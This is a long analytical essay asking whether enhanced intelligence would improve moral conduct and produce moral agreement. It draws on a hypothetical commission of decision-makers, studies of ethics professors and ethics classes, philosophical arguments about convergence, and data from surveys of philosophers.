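All these figures extend a straight line far beyond the data. An average person who gained 50 points would have an IQ of 150, which only about one person in 2,300 reaches now, so a random sample the size of Yeh and colleagues' would probably contain at most one. The relationship could flatten before that point. It could also become steeper, since Shamosh and Gray found stronger correlations in more intelligent samples, but Keidel and colleagues warn that this comparison was exploratory and drew on few studies.

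Even an accurate forecast of people's patience would not show whether they will act morally. The tasks measure how much people value their own money when it comes later, but Costa has to weigh her own money against other people's safety. If her shares paid out only after ten years, becoming more patient would strengthen the temptation. Brandt, who doesn't care about the risk at all, could be the most patient of the five commissioners.

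The tasks also fail to separate present bias from steady impatience, because the smaller sum is always available at once. Either could lead someone to take $100 today over $200 next month. More intelligent people could therefore have less impatience of the steady kind but break their plans as often as anyone else. There is also little evidence that the tasks measure willpower in general. Keidel and colleagues report that scores on self-control questionnaires correlate with discounting at only about 0.15 on average.

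### Intelligence and cooperation

People also need patience to keep an agreement that benefits them only in the long run. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, formed groups of players with higher or lower intelligence who were otherwise very similar, and had them play repeated games. They report that intelligence had a large positive effect on long-run cooperation. The effect was strong in games where a player could act for a short-run gain but lose more later.

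A simple example shows why intelligence would matter in such games. Suppose two players earn 3 points each in every round in which both cooperate, and 1 each when both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 5, and the partner gets nothing and never cooperates again. After each round there is a probability *p* that the game continues. A player facing a cooperative partner can expect the following totals:

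- Cooperating throughout: 3 / (1 − *p*)
- Cheating from now on: 5 + *p* / (1 − *p*)

Cooperating earns more points whenever *p* is above one half. A player who wants only points should therefore cooperate in a game that is likely to continue, and an intelligent player is more likely to realise this.

Brandt would probably cooperate in this game and still vote for the release, because the commission votes only once and people who are not yet born can't retaliate. The experiments give good reason to expect enhanced people to keep bargains with partners they will meet again. They provide much less evidence about one-off decisions whose victims have no power, and no direct evidence about akrasia, because a player who cheats may see nothing wrong with cheating in a game.

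Cooperation also depends on what players know about each other. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that players cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma (a game like the one above) when they were given information about each other's intelligence. More intelligent players had less trust in partners who were less able. In another game, where players benefit from coordinating but prefer different outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome when the payoffs were not very unequal. Enhanced commissioners would know that they were more intelligent than the public they were deciding for, so they might cooperate less with the public than with each other.

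### Ethics professors

Moral philosophers offer a different test, since they have had far more practice than most people at reasoning about right and wrong. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, surveyed 198 professors of ethics, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about eight matters:

- membership of an academic society
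- voting
- keeping in touch with one's mother
- eating meat
- donating blood and organs
- answering students' e-mails
- giving to charity
- answering surveys honestly

For each, the researchers compared what people said was right with what they said they did, and in some cases could check the conduct directly.

Ethicists stated somewhat stricter standards than the comparison groups, but *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel 2011) reports that they did not behave significantly better than both groups on any issue. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust) concludes that ethicists are neither more nor less likely than other professors to act in accord with the attitudes they express, although stricter standards with the same conduct might suggest that they fall further short of their own views. Of the three groups, ethicists showed the closest match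 between attitude and behaviour on voting, and the weakest on charitable donations. This may be because voting takes an hour or so every few years, while each additional donation costs more money. If so, the charity result is the better guide to Costa, whose vote could cost her a fortune.

The researchers measured conduct directly by sending professors student e-mails. According to the bioethics news site BioEdge, ethicists answered 62% of them and non-philosophers answered 58%, which is not a significant difference. Professors who claimed to answer at least 98% of such messages answered 64.3% on average. They fell far short of their claim, but this doesn't look like akrasia, because they seem to have believed, or at least said, that they were doing their duty. Poor memory, self-deception or a wish to look good would explain the gap, and some of the messages may never have reached them.

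A mismatch between attitude and conduct is ambiguous even when people describe their conduct accurately. An ethicist who says that professors ought to give more to charity but doesn't give more herself may be akratic. She may instead be repeating what her colleagues think, in which case she is closer to Brandt. She may also hold the view so tentatively that she thinks it reasonable not to act on it yet, or she may think that her own circumstances excuse her. The survey can't distinguish these cases because it didn't record what each person judged best, all things considered, when they acted.

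These studies do at least undermine the idea that moral expertise reliably leads to moral conduct. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) treat their results as a prima facie challenge to the view that explicit reasoning has substantial power over people's moral opinions and behaviour. The challenge is weaker than it may seem, because comparing three groups of professors reveals little about intelligence and can't show how the ethicists would have behaved if they had studied something else. Perhaps people who find it hard to behave well are more likely to take up ethics, and studying it improves them just enough to match their colleagues. There is no particular evidence for this, but a survey taken at one time can't rule it out.

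Schönegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. The results were almost the same, except that the ethicists there were more likely to be vegetarian. Studying ethics may have changed what they ate, or people who already worried about animals may have been more likely to become ethicists.

### Classes that changed what students ate

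Experiments can separate these explanations because the researchers decide who hears the argument. When Schwitzgebel (2013) reviewed the evidence in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, he found few experiments. Apart from work that relied on students' own reports, he found two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of donations to student charities. Together they suggested that ethics classes had no overall effect on behaviour, but he thought the research was too limited to support a firm conclusion.

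*Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports a later, larger experiment with 1,332 students in four philosophy classes. Some studied the ethics of eating meat, and a control group studied the ethics of giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes in a small group. The researchers measured behaviour outside the laboratory rather than relying on self-reports. According to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*, the share of meal-plan spending that went on meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who took the class on meat, with no sign of a rebound in the two months for which the researchers had data.

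*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021) reports a follow-up study of 730 students, who read James Rachels's "Basic Argument for Vegetarianism" and discussed it in small groups. The students again ate less meat. Half of them also watched a film promoting vegetarianism, with footage from factory farms, so the images as well as the argument may have influenced that half.

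Information about the climate had a similar effect in a randomised trial by Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante, who tracked the food that individual students bought. According to the abstract in The Vegan Society's *Eating to Save the Planet*, the effect was strongest in the semester of the intervention but lasted through the full academic year. *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante, 2023), a follow-up covering more than 100,000 meal choices, found that students who had received the information reduced their meat consumption by 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of reversal over three years. This makes it unlikely that they were only briefly trying to please their teachers.

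These experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than the surveys of professors, and they show that reasons and information can change everyday behaviour. But most of the meat-eating continued. The fall from 52% to 45%, a reduction of about 13%, could mean that roughly one student in eight gave up meat entirely and the rest ignored the argument, or that everyone cut down a little. If a few students acted fully on a new conviction, that would be a success for moral reasoning. But if nearly everyone was convinced and made only a small change, there was a great deal of weakness of will.

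The reduction need not involve any change in willpower. A student who first thinks about factory farming when she reads Rachels, and then stops buying chicken, has changed her judgement and acted on the new one. The class has done for her what accurate risk figures would do for Abbas. Ethics professors are more like Costa, who would learn nothing new from such a class. They have known the standard arguments about meat and charity for years, as have many of the philosophers in the comparison group, so any effect of first hearing them would have come before the survey began.

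Meat may also be an unusually easy case. A student in a cafeteria can easily choose a different dish, whereas a large donation leaves the donor with noticeably less money. To find out whether a class on the ethics of eating meat reduces weakness of will, researchers would have to ask students privately before the class whether they think eating meat is wrong. They could then compare what the students who already thought so buy afterwards with what the newly persuaded students buy. If only the newly persuaded bought less meat, the class would have improved their judgement without reducing weakness of will.

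## Working out which moral disagreements better reasoning could end

Dube and Eklund both vote the way they think is right, so more self-control would not bring them closer to agreement. More intelligence might, depending on why they disagree.

### Where moral disagreements come from

Many disputes that look moral are about facts. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different social consequences. Abbas and Eklund's dispute about the size of the risk is another example. Better reasoning should end such disputes when good evidence exists and both sides look at it fairly.

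Other disputes come from errors of reasoning. Suppose the commission considers ten technologies, each with an independent one-in-ten risk of disaster. A commissioner who would never accept a 50% risk might approve all ten without noticing that the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. She would admit the mistake once someone showed her the calculation.

Inconsistent principles are harder to repair. Suppose Dube thinks people living in 10,000 years matter as much as people living now, and so supports strict rules for burying nuclear waste. That clashes with Dube's reason for releasing the technology. Pointing out the clash gives Dube a reason to change one of these positions, but logic doesn't determine which. Dube could vote against release, or could stop worrying about nuclear waste and move even further from Eklund.

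Self-interest separates Brandt from Eklund, and no argument will show Brandt that he doesn't want to be rich. Perfect rationality would not end such conflicts even if everyone wanted the same kind of thing. In *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View*, Howard (2024) imagines two parents whose children are both drowning, with only one life-preserver. Each wants to save their own child, so their desires have the same form. Neither parent is confused, but they cannot both get what they want.

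People who share the same values may also weigh them differently. Suppose the release would save 1 million people alive today but carry a one-in-ten risk of the disaster, which would kill 50 million people not yet born. The expected number of future deaths is 5 million. Eklund counts a future life the same as a present one, so the expected loss is five times the gain. Dube cares about future people too, but gives each of them a tenth of the weight, so the expected loss counts as only 500,000 deaths and the release looks worthwhile. Anyone who gives future lives a weight below 0.2 will side with Dube, and nobody can work out what the weight should be by studying the technology.

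The facts can still determine whether the two vote the same way. If the true risk fell to one in a hundred, the expected number of future deaths would be 500,000, and Eklund would also vote for release. They would still disagree just as much about what matters.

The remaining source of disagreement is fundamental difference, which would persist even after every error of fact or logic was corrected. Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, also requires both sides to be willing to change their views in light of new evidence before a disagreement counts as fundamental. Dube and Eklund's dispute about weights might be fundamental. The case would be clearer if Dube thought that people not yet born have no claim on us at all, because then no change in the size of the risk would change Dube's vote.

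Nobody can directly observe that a disagreement is fundamental, because nobody is fully informed. People can only correct the mistakes they find and see what disagreement remains.

### Disagreement caused by limited mental resources

Two people with the same values and the same information can also disagree because neither can think about everything. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe a trade-off between *breadth*, which is how many people and relationships a reasoner considers separately, and *depth*, which is how many steps ahead the reasoner looks. In their model, the cost of thinking is

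α*b* + β*bH*ᵖ

where *b* is breadth, *H* is depth, α and β are positive constants, and *p* is at least 1. Someone with a fixed budget who considers more people therefore cannot look as far ahead. If *p* is 1 and looking ahead accounts for nearly all the cost, doubling the breadth halves the depth.

Their worked example is a small online network of two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links them. A moderator can sanction the extremists only, or the connector as well. Sanctioning the connector quickly stops polarisation from spreading, but it also causes resentment, which slowly reaches everyone through the connector's links. Over two steps, sanctioning all three accounts scores better (−0.088, against −0.297 for the extremists only). Over ten steps the order reverses (−0.715 against −0.581), and over an unlimited horizon the gap is wider (−0.955 against −0.634). So two moderators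 who judge outcomes by the same standard will choose differently if one looks two steps ahead and the other looks ten. A moderator who treats the three accounts as one group can't choose the better long-run option, sanctioning only the extremists, however far ahead he looks.

Cognitive enhancement should reduce this kind of disagreement, because it lets everyone reason further and brings their estimates closer to the same correct answer. But it may increase disagreement along the way. Suppose two moderators both look two steps ahead and agree on a wrong answer. If only one of them becomes able to look ten steps ahead, they will start to disagree.

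Kanwal and colleagues assume that everyone has the same moral objective, so they show that limited resources *can* cause disagreement, but not how often they do. They also suggest that rival ethical theories are different ways of using limited resources. Utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total welfare, uses them for breadth, and contractualism, which is based on whether each person could reasonably object, uses them for depth. This is hard to accept as a full explanation, because their utilitarian formula adds up everyone's welfare while their contractualist one depends only on whoever does worst. Those two rules would often give different answers even to someone with unlimited resources.

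### Ideal observers

Several philosophers have tried to describe what moral judgement would be like without these limits. Firth (1951), in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, gave the best-known version. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, explains that on such theories an action is right if and only if an ideal observer, usually omniscient, impartial and consistent, would approve of it. On this view the observer's approval makes the action right, rather than merely being a reliable sign that it is. Kawall quotes an early supporter who thought the theory explained why we value advice from knowledgeable, impartial and consistent people.

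An ideal observer would not share Abbas's mistake, add up risks wrongly or have a stake in the outcome. But this description doesn't settle how much weight to give a future life. Two observers could know everything and favour nobody, and still react differently if one felt more strongly about present suffering. *Ethical absolutism* requires all ideal observers to react alike, which is the point in dispute. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory as allowing genuine disagreement, since Dube and Eklund would be making rival claims about the same observer. That explains what they are arguing about, but it doesn't show that the observer has a single reaction that would make one of them right.

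Critics also object that ordinary people cannot know how an omniscient being would react. Kawall replies that we can predict a reaction without sharing the point of view behind it, just as we can predict what a bat will do without having echolocation. We can be confident, for instance, that an ideal observer would disapprove of torture. This is a good reply for cases like torture, but people mostly agree about those already. Kawall accepts that we will sometimes get complex cases wrong, and the commission's decision is surely a complex case.

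In the 1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised a deeper problem for related theories that define a person's good as whatever she would want with full information. Sobel doubted that anyone could take in what every possible life would be like, because some experiences depend on not having had others. Someone who has lived in a dozen cultures can't also know what it is like to have known only one. Rosati argued that gaining so much information could change a person so much that it would be unclear why the new person's wishes should determine what is good for the old one. If they are right, there may be no single answer to what Dube would think with full information. The answer may depend on what Dube learns first and how much Dube has changed by the end.

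### The argument from past agreement

Michael Smith offered evidence that rational people would converge, instead of building it into a definition. According to Hassan, Smith's 1994 book *The Moral Problem* makes three points:

- People already agree about many moral questions.
- Moral argument has helped to end disputes that once looked just as hopeless as today's, such as those over slavery, workers' rights and democracy.
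- We can often explain the disputes that remain in ways that do not threaten convergence, for instance by poor reasoning or ignorance.

Smith inferred that fully rational and informed people would agree, and that the best explanation of the trend is that people are discovering moral truths. He also expected the desires of fully rational and informed people to converge, because he thought that someone who reasons well will come to desire what she comes to believe is desirable. A good argument would therefore change what she wants as well as what she thinks. Michael Huemer has since argued that the trend is too broad to be a coincidence, because it covers war, torture, slavery and women's suffrage in virtually every country.

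Nick Bostrom has suggested a reason why the remaining disagreements might also end. In a passage from *Superintelligence* that Moorhouse and MacAskill quote, he speculates that philosophy has progressed slowly because the human brain is badly suited to it, and compares our most celebrated philosophers to "dogs walking on their hind legs". If he is right, their failure to agree about how much future people matter is only weak evidence that the question has no answer. It isn't evidence that there is an answer either, since philosophers would disagree for centuries whether the question had no answer or was just too hard for humans.

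Hassan accepts for the sake of argument that moral views have converged, and asks what caused it. A moral argument can win people over for reasons unrelated to its merits, such as the speaker's eloquence or good looks, or the audience's fear of standing out. In an experiment by M. A. Sherif, people's judgements of how a spot of light appeared to move differed greatly at first, but drew together once they had to describe the movement to a group. Some past arguments were addressed to people in no position to object, such as minorities under colonial rule.

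Views can converge without argument. Hassan points out that more and more people use the same mobile phones and wear the same brands of trainers, and nobody thinks this shows that they have reasoned their way to a truth. Governments have also pressured dissenters. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe how the US federal government pressed the Mormon Church to give up polygamy until its president announced a revelation against it in 1890. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

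Huemer would reply that such stories explain individual cases but not a worldwide trend. Hassan answers that a general mechanism could produce the trend without any moral facts. The philosopher Shaun Nichols offers one candidate, that norms which fit human emotions are more likely to survive. This leaves a gap in Smith's inference, but it does not show that pressure or emotion caused most of the trend. The classroom experiments on eating meat are some evidence that arguments can change people's conduct, although those students talked in small groups and may have influenced each other as Sherif's subjects did.

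How enhancement would affect moral disagreement depends heavily on why people came to agree in the past. If they agreed because they reasoned better, enhancing their reasoning should produce more agreement. If they agreed because of rhetoric and social pressure, people who can see through rhetoric and resist pressure may agree less. Many past reforms also depended on campaigns by the people who suffered, but Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that chickens and people not yet born can't campaign for themselves.

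Smith no longer defends his original argument. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names echo Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each tries to make all his beliefs fit together, carefully considers the other's premises, and finds good grounds to reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. To say which of them is the ideal reasoner, we would have to know whose premises deserve belief. But we could know that only if we already knew the moral truth, which the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to establish.

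Smith now hopes to derive moral requirements from the nature of agency, or what it is to have desires and act on them. Any reflective being would then have the same obligations. If the derivation works, better reasoners should come to accept it, whatever moral views they start with. Shinger would still need persuading, because Smith thinks the derivation supports a morality of duties rather than a standard utilitarian one.

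### Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument against convergence

Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is unlikely that most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. Their standard is demanding because they believe only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so people would have to agree about nearly everything important.

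They begin by noting that people with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. This agreement may exist because these goods are useful for almost any purpose, rather than because people share the same underlying values. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter will both want people to be healthy. With far more advanced technology, their ideals could diverge. The best life on the first view might be undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy.

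This removes a reason to expect convergence, but it isn't evidence of divergence, since people who agree about useful goods might also agree about the rest. Losing that reason also matters less for some plans than for others. A commission deciding whether to release a cure can make much of the progress it needs because its members all value health. They will need to agree about ultimate values only when they decide what to do with a future in which everyone is already healthy and rich.

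The argument then divides according to whether there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks, as moral realists hold. If there are, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the correct moral view to strike most people as weird and even alien, which makes it unlikely that people would act on it. If moral belief necessarily motivates, as internalists think, people may prefer not to find out what is right, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. If moral belief does not necessarily motivate, they may find out and carry on as before. Justin Clarke-Doane (2026) makes a related point about realism in general, arguing in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that even knowing the facts about what we ought to do "does not settle what to do".

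The argument depends mostly on the claim that moral truth would seem alien, which is hard to assess because nobody knows what the truth would be. Equality between men and women would have seemed outlandish to most people a few centuries ago, and millions of people now act on it. But that change took many generations, and Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that explanation could make such a change much faster. They ask us to imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

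The priest is a better analogy for ordinary people with brilliant advisers than for people who have become brilliant themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that an argument which would persuade someone after millions of years of reflection may not persuade her quickly, given her actual abilities. Enhancement would change those abilities. They also acknowledge that, if a strong form of realism is true, reflection might itself create the desire to do what is best. This part of the argument therefore gives less reason for pessimism about enhanced people than about everyone else, though Brandt, who could follow every step and not care, remains a reason for pessimism.

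For the case where realism is false, Moorhouse and MacAskill concentrate on subjectivism, which in its simplest form holds that one outcome is better than another for you if you prefer it. People plainly have different preferences. A more sophisticated subjectivist appeals to what an idealised version of you would prefer, and different people's idealised selves might agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that they would agree only if everyone used much the same method of idealisation. A subjectivist who doubts that any values are objectively correct has little reason to think that any one method of idealisation is objectively correct.

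Without a single correct method, they see too many *free parameters*, meaning choices that neither facts nor logic settle. Some belong to ethics itself. Even two people who both become utilitarians and care only about pleasure would have to agree on what pleasure is, which of a vast range of possible experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Other free parameters belong to the method of reflection:

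- how much weight to give intuitions compared with simple theories
- how to resolve conflicts between one's own preferences
- which arguments to count as persuasive
- how far to let reflection carry one away from one's present views

Humans have much in common, and that might settle some of these choices. Perhaps everyone would come to favour whatever experiences attract people most. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that many people already value experiences that are unpleasant in other contexts, such as hard exercise and sad films. A better argument for agreement may be that people could come to want other people's wishes to be fulfilled. Two people with this desire could agree on a future that suits them both even if their tastes differ. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this hope to a six-year-old's belief that she and her classmate will be best friends for ever. The comparison fits attachments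 to particular people, which often fade as people change, better than it fits a general principle of respecting other people's wishes. Still, nothing guarantees that everyone would keep that principle after long reflection.

### How far reflection could take people apart

A thousand years of reflection could create moral disagreements as well as end them. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes two extreme outcomes. Very similar values might end up far apart as people rethink their concepts, because the process is sensitive to small initial differences. Or very different values might converge, because they turn out to concern different aspects of the same thing.

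Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the first possibility with a random walk. Two people who set out from the same spot and walk 10 metres are still near each other, but if they walk 100 miles, a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. Moral views can be treated as points on a map. Two people start at the same point, and each stage of reflection moves each of them one unit in an independent random direction. After *n* stages, the gap between them is the sum of 2*n* independent steps. The average squared distance is therefore 2*n*, and the typical distance is √(2*n*), which is 4.5 units after 10 stages and 45 after 1,000.

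Now add a pull towards a common view. Before each new step, each person moves 10% of the way towards that view, which multiplies the squared distance between them by 0.9², or 0.81. The new steps then add 2. The distance stops growing when these effects balance:

*d*² = 0.81*d*² + 2, so *d*² = 2 / 0.19 ≈ 10.5 and *d* ≈ 3.2

The table also shows what a pull of only 1% would do.

| Stages of reflection | Distance with no pull | With a 1% pull | With a 10% pull |
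|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 14 | 9.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 10 | 3.2 |

A weak tendency for reflection to bring people into agreement is almost impossible to detect over a short period, but it makes an enormous difference over a long one. So how much people agree after a few decades of reflection may be poor evidence of whether they would agree after much longer.

The pull could come from moral truth, but it could equally come from shared emotions or fear of the neighbours. The two people would end up just as close if the view they converged on were wrong. If Shinger feels a 10% pull towards one view and Shcanlon feels a 10% pull towards another view 20 units away from it, they will end up about 20 units apart however long they reflect.

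The model's assumption that the two people's steps are independent may be too pessimistic, since human brains are similar. But even if the steps had a correlation of 0.9, the two people would typically be about 14 units apart after 1,000 stages with no pull. More hopefully, people's views may settle as they reflect. If each step were 1% shorter than the last, the typical distance would never exceed about 10 units. This may seem plausible to people who have changed their minds less with each decade, although tiredness or stubbornness can also make people settle.

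Agreeing on every important question is harder than agreeing on most of them. Suppose a good future depends on 20 independent moral questions, and two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each. They can expect to agree on 18, but the chance that they agree on all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. For an even chance of agreeing on all 20, they would need a nearly 97% chance of agreeing on each.

The chance of complete agreement also depends on whether the answers are independent. If all 20 followed from a single theory, and the two people had a 90% chance of agreeing on it, they would have a 90% chance of complete agreement. How much complete agreement matters depends on how much of the future's value each disagreement removes. Two disagreements would leave 90% of the value if each removed a twentieth of it, but only a quarter if each halved it. Moorhouse and MacAskill believe that good futures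 are a narrow target, which puts them closer to the second case. Anyone who rejects that belief has much less reason to worry about incomplete agreement.

### Deferring to equally good reasoners

Highly rational people might also move toward agreement by treating each other's opinions as evidence. Suppose Dube and Eklund discover that they are equally intelligent, well informed and fair-minded. Each might then give their own intuitions no special weight. They could reach the same verdict, which is enough for a vote, even if their intuitions still differed.

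In the earlier example, Dube gave a future life a weight of 0.1 and Eklund gave it a weight of 1. If they split the difference at 0.55, the expected loss of 5 million future lives counts as 2.75 million, more than the 1 million lives the release would save, so Dube now opposes the release. But if nine people shared Dube's original weight and only Eklund disagreed, the average would be 0.19, just below the threshold of 0.2, and all ten would vote for release. Deference produces agreement in both cases, but the conclusion depends on who takes part.

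Deference would also require Eklund and Dube to accept each other as equals. Shinger and Shcanlon do not, because each thinks the other relies on bad premises, and more intelligence could make each better at explaining what is wrong with those premises. Deference also makes sense only if there is a correct answer and their opinions are evidence about it. If no weight is objectively correct, Dube can learn from Eklund's sincere conviction what Eklund cares about, but not what Dube should care about. They might still strike a bargain, but neither would have a reason to change their mind.

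## Checking whether better reasoners agree about values

If better reasoning leads people towards a common moral view, there should already be some signs of this. Moral philosophers should agree more than they used to, clever people should be fairer to opinions they reject, and countries' values should grow more alike as their citizens become better educated and informed. There is evidence on each of these predictions, but people can agree about what to do and still disagree about what matters, as Dube and Eklund would if the risk were only one in a hundred.

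### What philosophers believe

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a survey of academic philosophers from late 2020. Of the 7,685 invited, 1,785 (23%) completed it. They could select more than one theory of ethics that they accepted or leaned towards. Virtue ethics, which starts from good character, got 37%. Deontology, which starts from duties, got 32%, and consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, got 31%.

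The table gives the results for several moral questions. For theories of ethics, it counts only people who chose a single theory. The last column, calculated from the survey's figures, gives the chance that two randomly chosen respondents who both take a side take the same one. If philosophers picked their answers at random, this chance would be 33% for theories of ethics and 50% for the other questions.

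| Question | Most common answer | Main alternatives | Chance that two philosophers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which theory of ethics is right? | Virtue ethics, 25% | Consequentialism, 21%; deontology, 20% | 34% |
| Is moral realism true? | Yes, 62% | No, 26% | 58% |
| Is it permissible to eat meat? | Yes, 48% | No, 45% | 50% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No, 75% | Yes, 18% | 69% |
| Is abortion in the first three months permissible? | Yes, 82% | No, 13% | 76% |

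Philosophers agree about which moral theory is right hardly more often than they would by chance. They agree much more about abortion and capital punishment, but not about eating meat. They can agree about a case while disagreeing about theory because different theories often support the same verdict. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Among respondents, 63% would divert it and 13% would not, so many people who reject consequentialism must agree with consequentialists about this case. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the trolley's path. 22% would push him and 56% would not.

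Philosophers do agree about some things closer to ultimate values. When Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers whether they would enter an "experience machine", which would simulate a life of whatever experiences they liked, 77% said no and 13% said yes. Most philosophers apparently want something besides pleasant experiences, but they agree less about what that is. When asked what makes a life go well, 53% favoured a list of objective goods, 19% the satisfaction of desires and 13% pleasure or experience alone. People who accept an objective list can still disagree about what belongs on it.

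Even the agreement about abortion may have little to do with moral reasoning. Accepting that abortion is permissible correlated at −0.65 with believing in God, one of the strongest correlations in the survey, and 67% of respondents were atheists. Philosophers may agree about abortion mainly because most of them have rejected religion, or because religious people are less likely to become philosophers. If philosophers were as religious as the general public, they would probably be more divided about abortion, even if they reasoned just as well.

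The survey probably overstates how much good reasoners disagree about morality as a whole. People who become philosophers tend to like unsettled questions, and they build careers by finding fault with each other's answers. The survey also leaves out moral questions they agree on, such as whether slavery is permissible. But the respondents also resemble each other in ways that would make them agree more, since 80% described themselves as belonging to the analytic tradition and more than half worked in the United States. It is hard to say which bias is larger, and it probably varies by question.

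The previous section imagined two people with a 90% chance of agreeing on each of 20 moral questions. The chance of agreement is well below 90% for every question in the table. If two philosophers had a 76% chance of agreeing on each question, as they do on abortion, and their answers were independent, about one pair in 250 would agree on all 20. Their answers are not independent, so the true chance would be higher, but a plan should not depend on complete agreement among moral experts.

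In a survey, 70% of philosophers said that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19% denied it. The question was about disagreement in general rather than about values, but the answers suggest that few philosophers expect good reasoning alone to bring everyone to the same view.

### Changes since 2009 and differences between specialists

Philosophers who disagree now may still be slowly converging. Bourget and Chalmers had run a similar survey in 2009, and they compared the answers from about 100 leading departments in both surveys. The comparison also includes only people who chose a single answer.

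- **Theories of ethics:** Deontology fell from 26% to 23% and consequentialism from 24% to 21%, while virtue ethics stayed at 18%. The chance that two people who each chose one theory chose the same one was 34% in both years.
- **Moral realism:** Support rose from 56% to 60%, which raised the chance of agreement from 56% to 58%.
- **The trolley problem:** The share who would not divert the trolley rose from 8% to 12%, which lowered the chance of agreement from 82% to 74%.

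Between 2009 and 2020, philosophers came no closer to agreeing about theory, and they moved slightly apart on a case that most of them had thought easy. They also came no closer to settling whether moral judgements necessarily motivate, which determines whether Brandt can really judge the release wrong. In these departments, a small internalist lead in 2009 had become a small externalist lead by 2020.

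Some philosophers answered both surveys. Most of the overall shifts within this group were below 2 percentage points, and the largest was towards not diverting the trolley. Bourget and Chalmers take the small shifts to support the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds. That impression is probably right, though individual changes that cancel out don't show up in an overall shift. Eleven years is also too short to reveal a weak tendency towards agreement.

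If expertise produced agreement, specialists in ethics would agree with each other more than other philosophers do. In some cases they do. Among respondents who took a side, 88% of specialists in normative ethics would divert the trolley, compared with 82% of other philosophers, and 24% would push the man off the footbridge, compared with 29%. On eating meat, specialists are about as divided as other philosophers but lean the other way. Among those who gave a definite answer, 41% of applied ethicists think it is permissible, compared with 55% of other philosophers.

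These differences don't show that studying a question changes people's answers. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, 78% believe in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers, and the obvious explanation is that believers are more likely to choose that field. Bourget and Chalmers note that specializing can change people's views and that people's views can lead them to specialize, and that the survey data are not enough to determine which happened.

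### Whether training protects against irrelevant influences

Some moral disagreement comes from things nobody thinks should matter, such as the order in which people hear two cases. Good reasoners should be able to remove this kind of disagreement even if they can't remove any other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of cases influenced philosophers' moral judgements about as much as other people's.

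*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* describes their later attempt to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two runaway-boxcar cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). One case involved switching the boxcar to another track. In the other, the participant imagined either pushing someone in front of the boxcar or dropping him there through a trapdoor. Half the participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

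People gave switching an average rating of 3.2 if they saw it first and 4.2 if they saw it after pushing, a shift from mild approval to mild disapproval. When switching came first, 24% thought it morally equivalent to pushing, compared with 45% when it came second. Philosophers were about as susceptible to this as everyone else, including those who claimed expertise on these problems and those who said they already had a stable opinion. Among ethics specialists, 26% rated the two cases as equivalent in one order and 56% in the other. Among other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

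The instructions to reflect did not help either. Participants who received them spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for those who did not, but order influenced them just as much. This is evidence that an extra minute of thought doesn't reduce the effect of order, but it is little evidence about an extra year. The people with stable opinions are a better test of long reflection, since many of them had presumably thought about trolley problems for years.

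Wording had an even larger effect. In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Programme A would save 200 of them, while programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. A second version describes the same programmes by how many people would die. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers chose programme B or its equivalent when they read about deaths, but only 32% when they read about lives saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%.

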